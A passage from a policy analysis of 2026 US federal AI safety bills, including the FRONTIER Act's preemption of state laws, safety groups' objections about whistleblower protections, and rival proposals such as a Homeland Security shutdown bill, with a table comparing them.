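If the clause does override those laws, it would do so as soon as the bill became law, a year before federal safety frameworks and yearly audits became compulsory. Verifiers would take longer, because the licensing rules alone could take 180 days, and developers would have a year after the first license to hire one. According to Senator Wiener's office, Illinois passed the country's first requirement for outside safety audits in 2026. The state might lose that requirement well before a federal verifier started work. Khan found the same danger in OpenAI's blueprint. Congress could avoid it by letting each state rule stand until the matching federal duty begins.

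On September 16, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders. The groups asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, binding safety standards set by the government, and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The July bill partly meets the last two demands, and Trahan's November revisions would meet the first.

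The revisions may therefore win over Democrats who rejected the June draft, but they remove much of what the draft offered to supporters of preemption. The bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate. Letting the federal rules override only equivalent or weaker state laws might be a workable compromise, though companies would gain less from it.

### Objections from safety groups

Safety groups were divided over the July bill, and several praised it with reservations. In comments collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but wanted changes. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

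The bill's text largely supports that criticism. Any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But the under secretary would not have to read such a report, and the bill provides no similar channel for other violations, such as misleading a verifier. It also omits the June draft's ban on retaliation. Restoring that ban would impose little burden and would help the government learn what companies leave out of their own reports.

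### The rival bills

Also on November 19, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, presents the plan as broader than a single fix, but an outline cannot settle the questions of wording that matter so much in the FRONTIER Act.

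Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a narrower bipartisan bill after the Hugging Face attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That department knows more than Commerce about protecting power grids and hospitals, but it would depend on others for information about what a model could do, which the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would supply.

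The two bills could also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law may authorize a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to the act's emergency section. If Congress passed both without adding such a reference, a company could argue that a shutdown order from Homeland Security was unenforceable.

The American AI Security Act followed on September 18. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes its requirement as mandatory, unlike the voluntary testing in Trump's June order. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in July. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, rather than by training compute. Warner's proposal would therefore cover an efficient but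 dangerous model that the FRONTIER Act would miss, provided that someone had tested the model.

| Proposal | Main federal power | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Safety frameworks and audits | Discussion draft, released June 4 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers and emergency orders | Introduced July 23 and referred to two House committees |
| Trahan's revisions | A Commerce office that can order corrections | Summary released November 19 |
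| SAFE AI Act | To be set out in a bill | Outline released November 19 |
| Lieu's bill | Shutdown orders from Homeland Security | Announced July 23 |
| American AI Security Act | A mandatory requirement in place of voluntary testing | Introduced September 18 |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred first to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the Science Committee. On September 16, ten House members, including Obernolte, Trahan, Lieu, Beyer and Jacobs, wrote to House leaders asking them to advance bipartisan AI bills urgently, according to Lori Trahan's office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Any of these bills still pending will lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors can then reintroduce them, possibly while the Senate is still debating a select committee.
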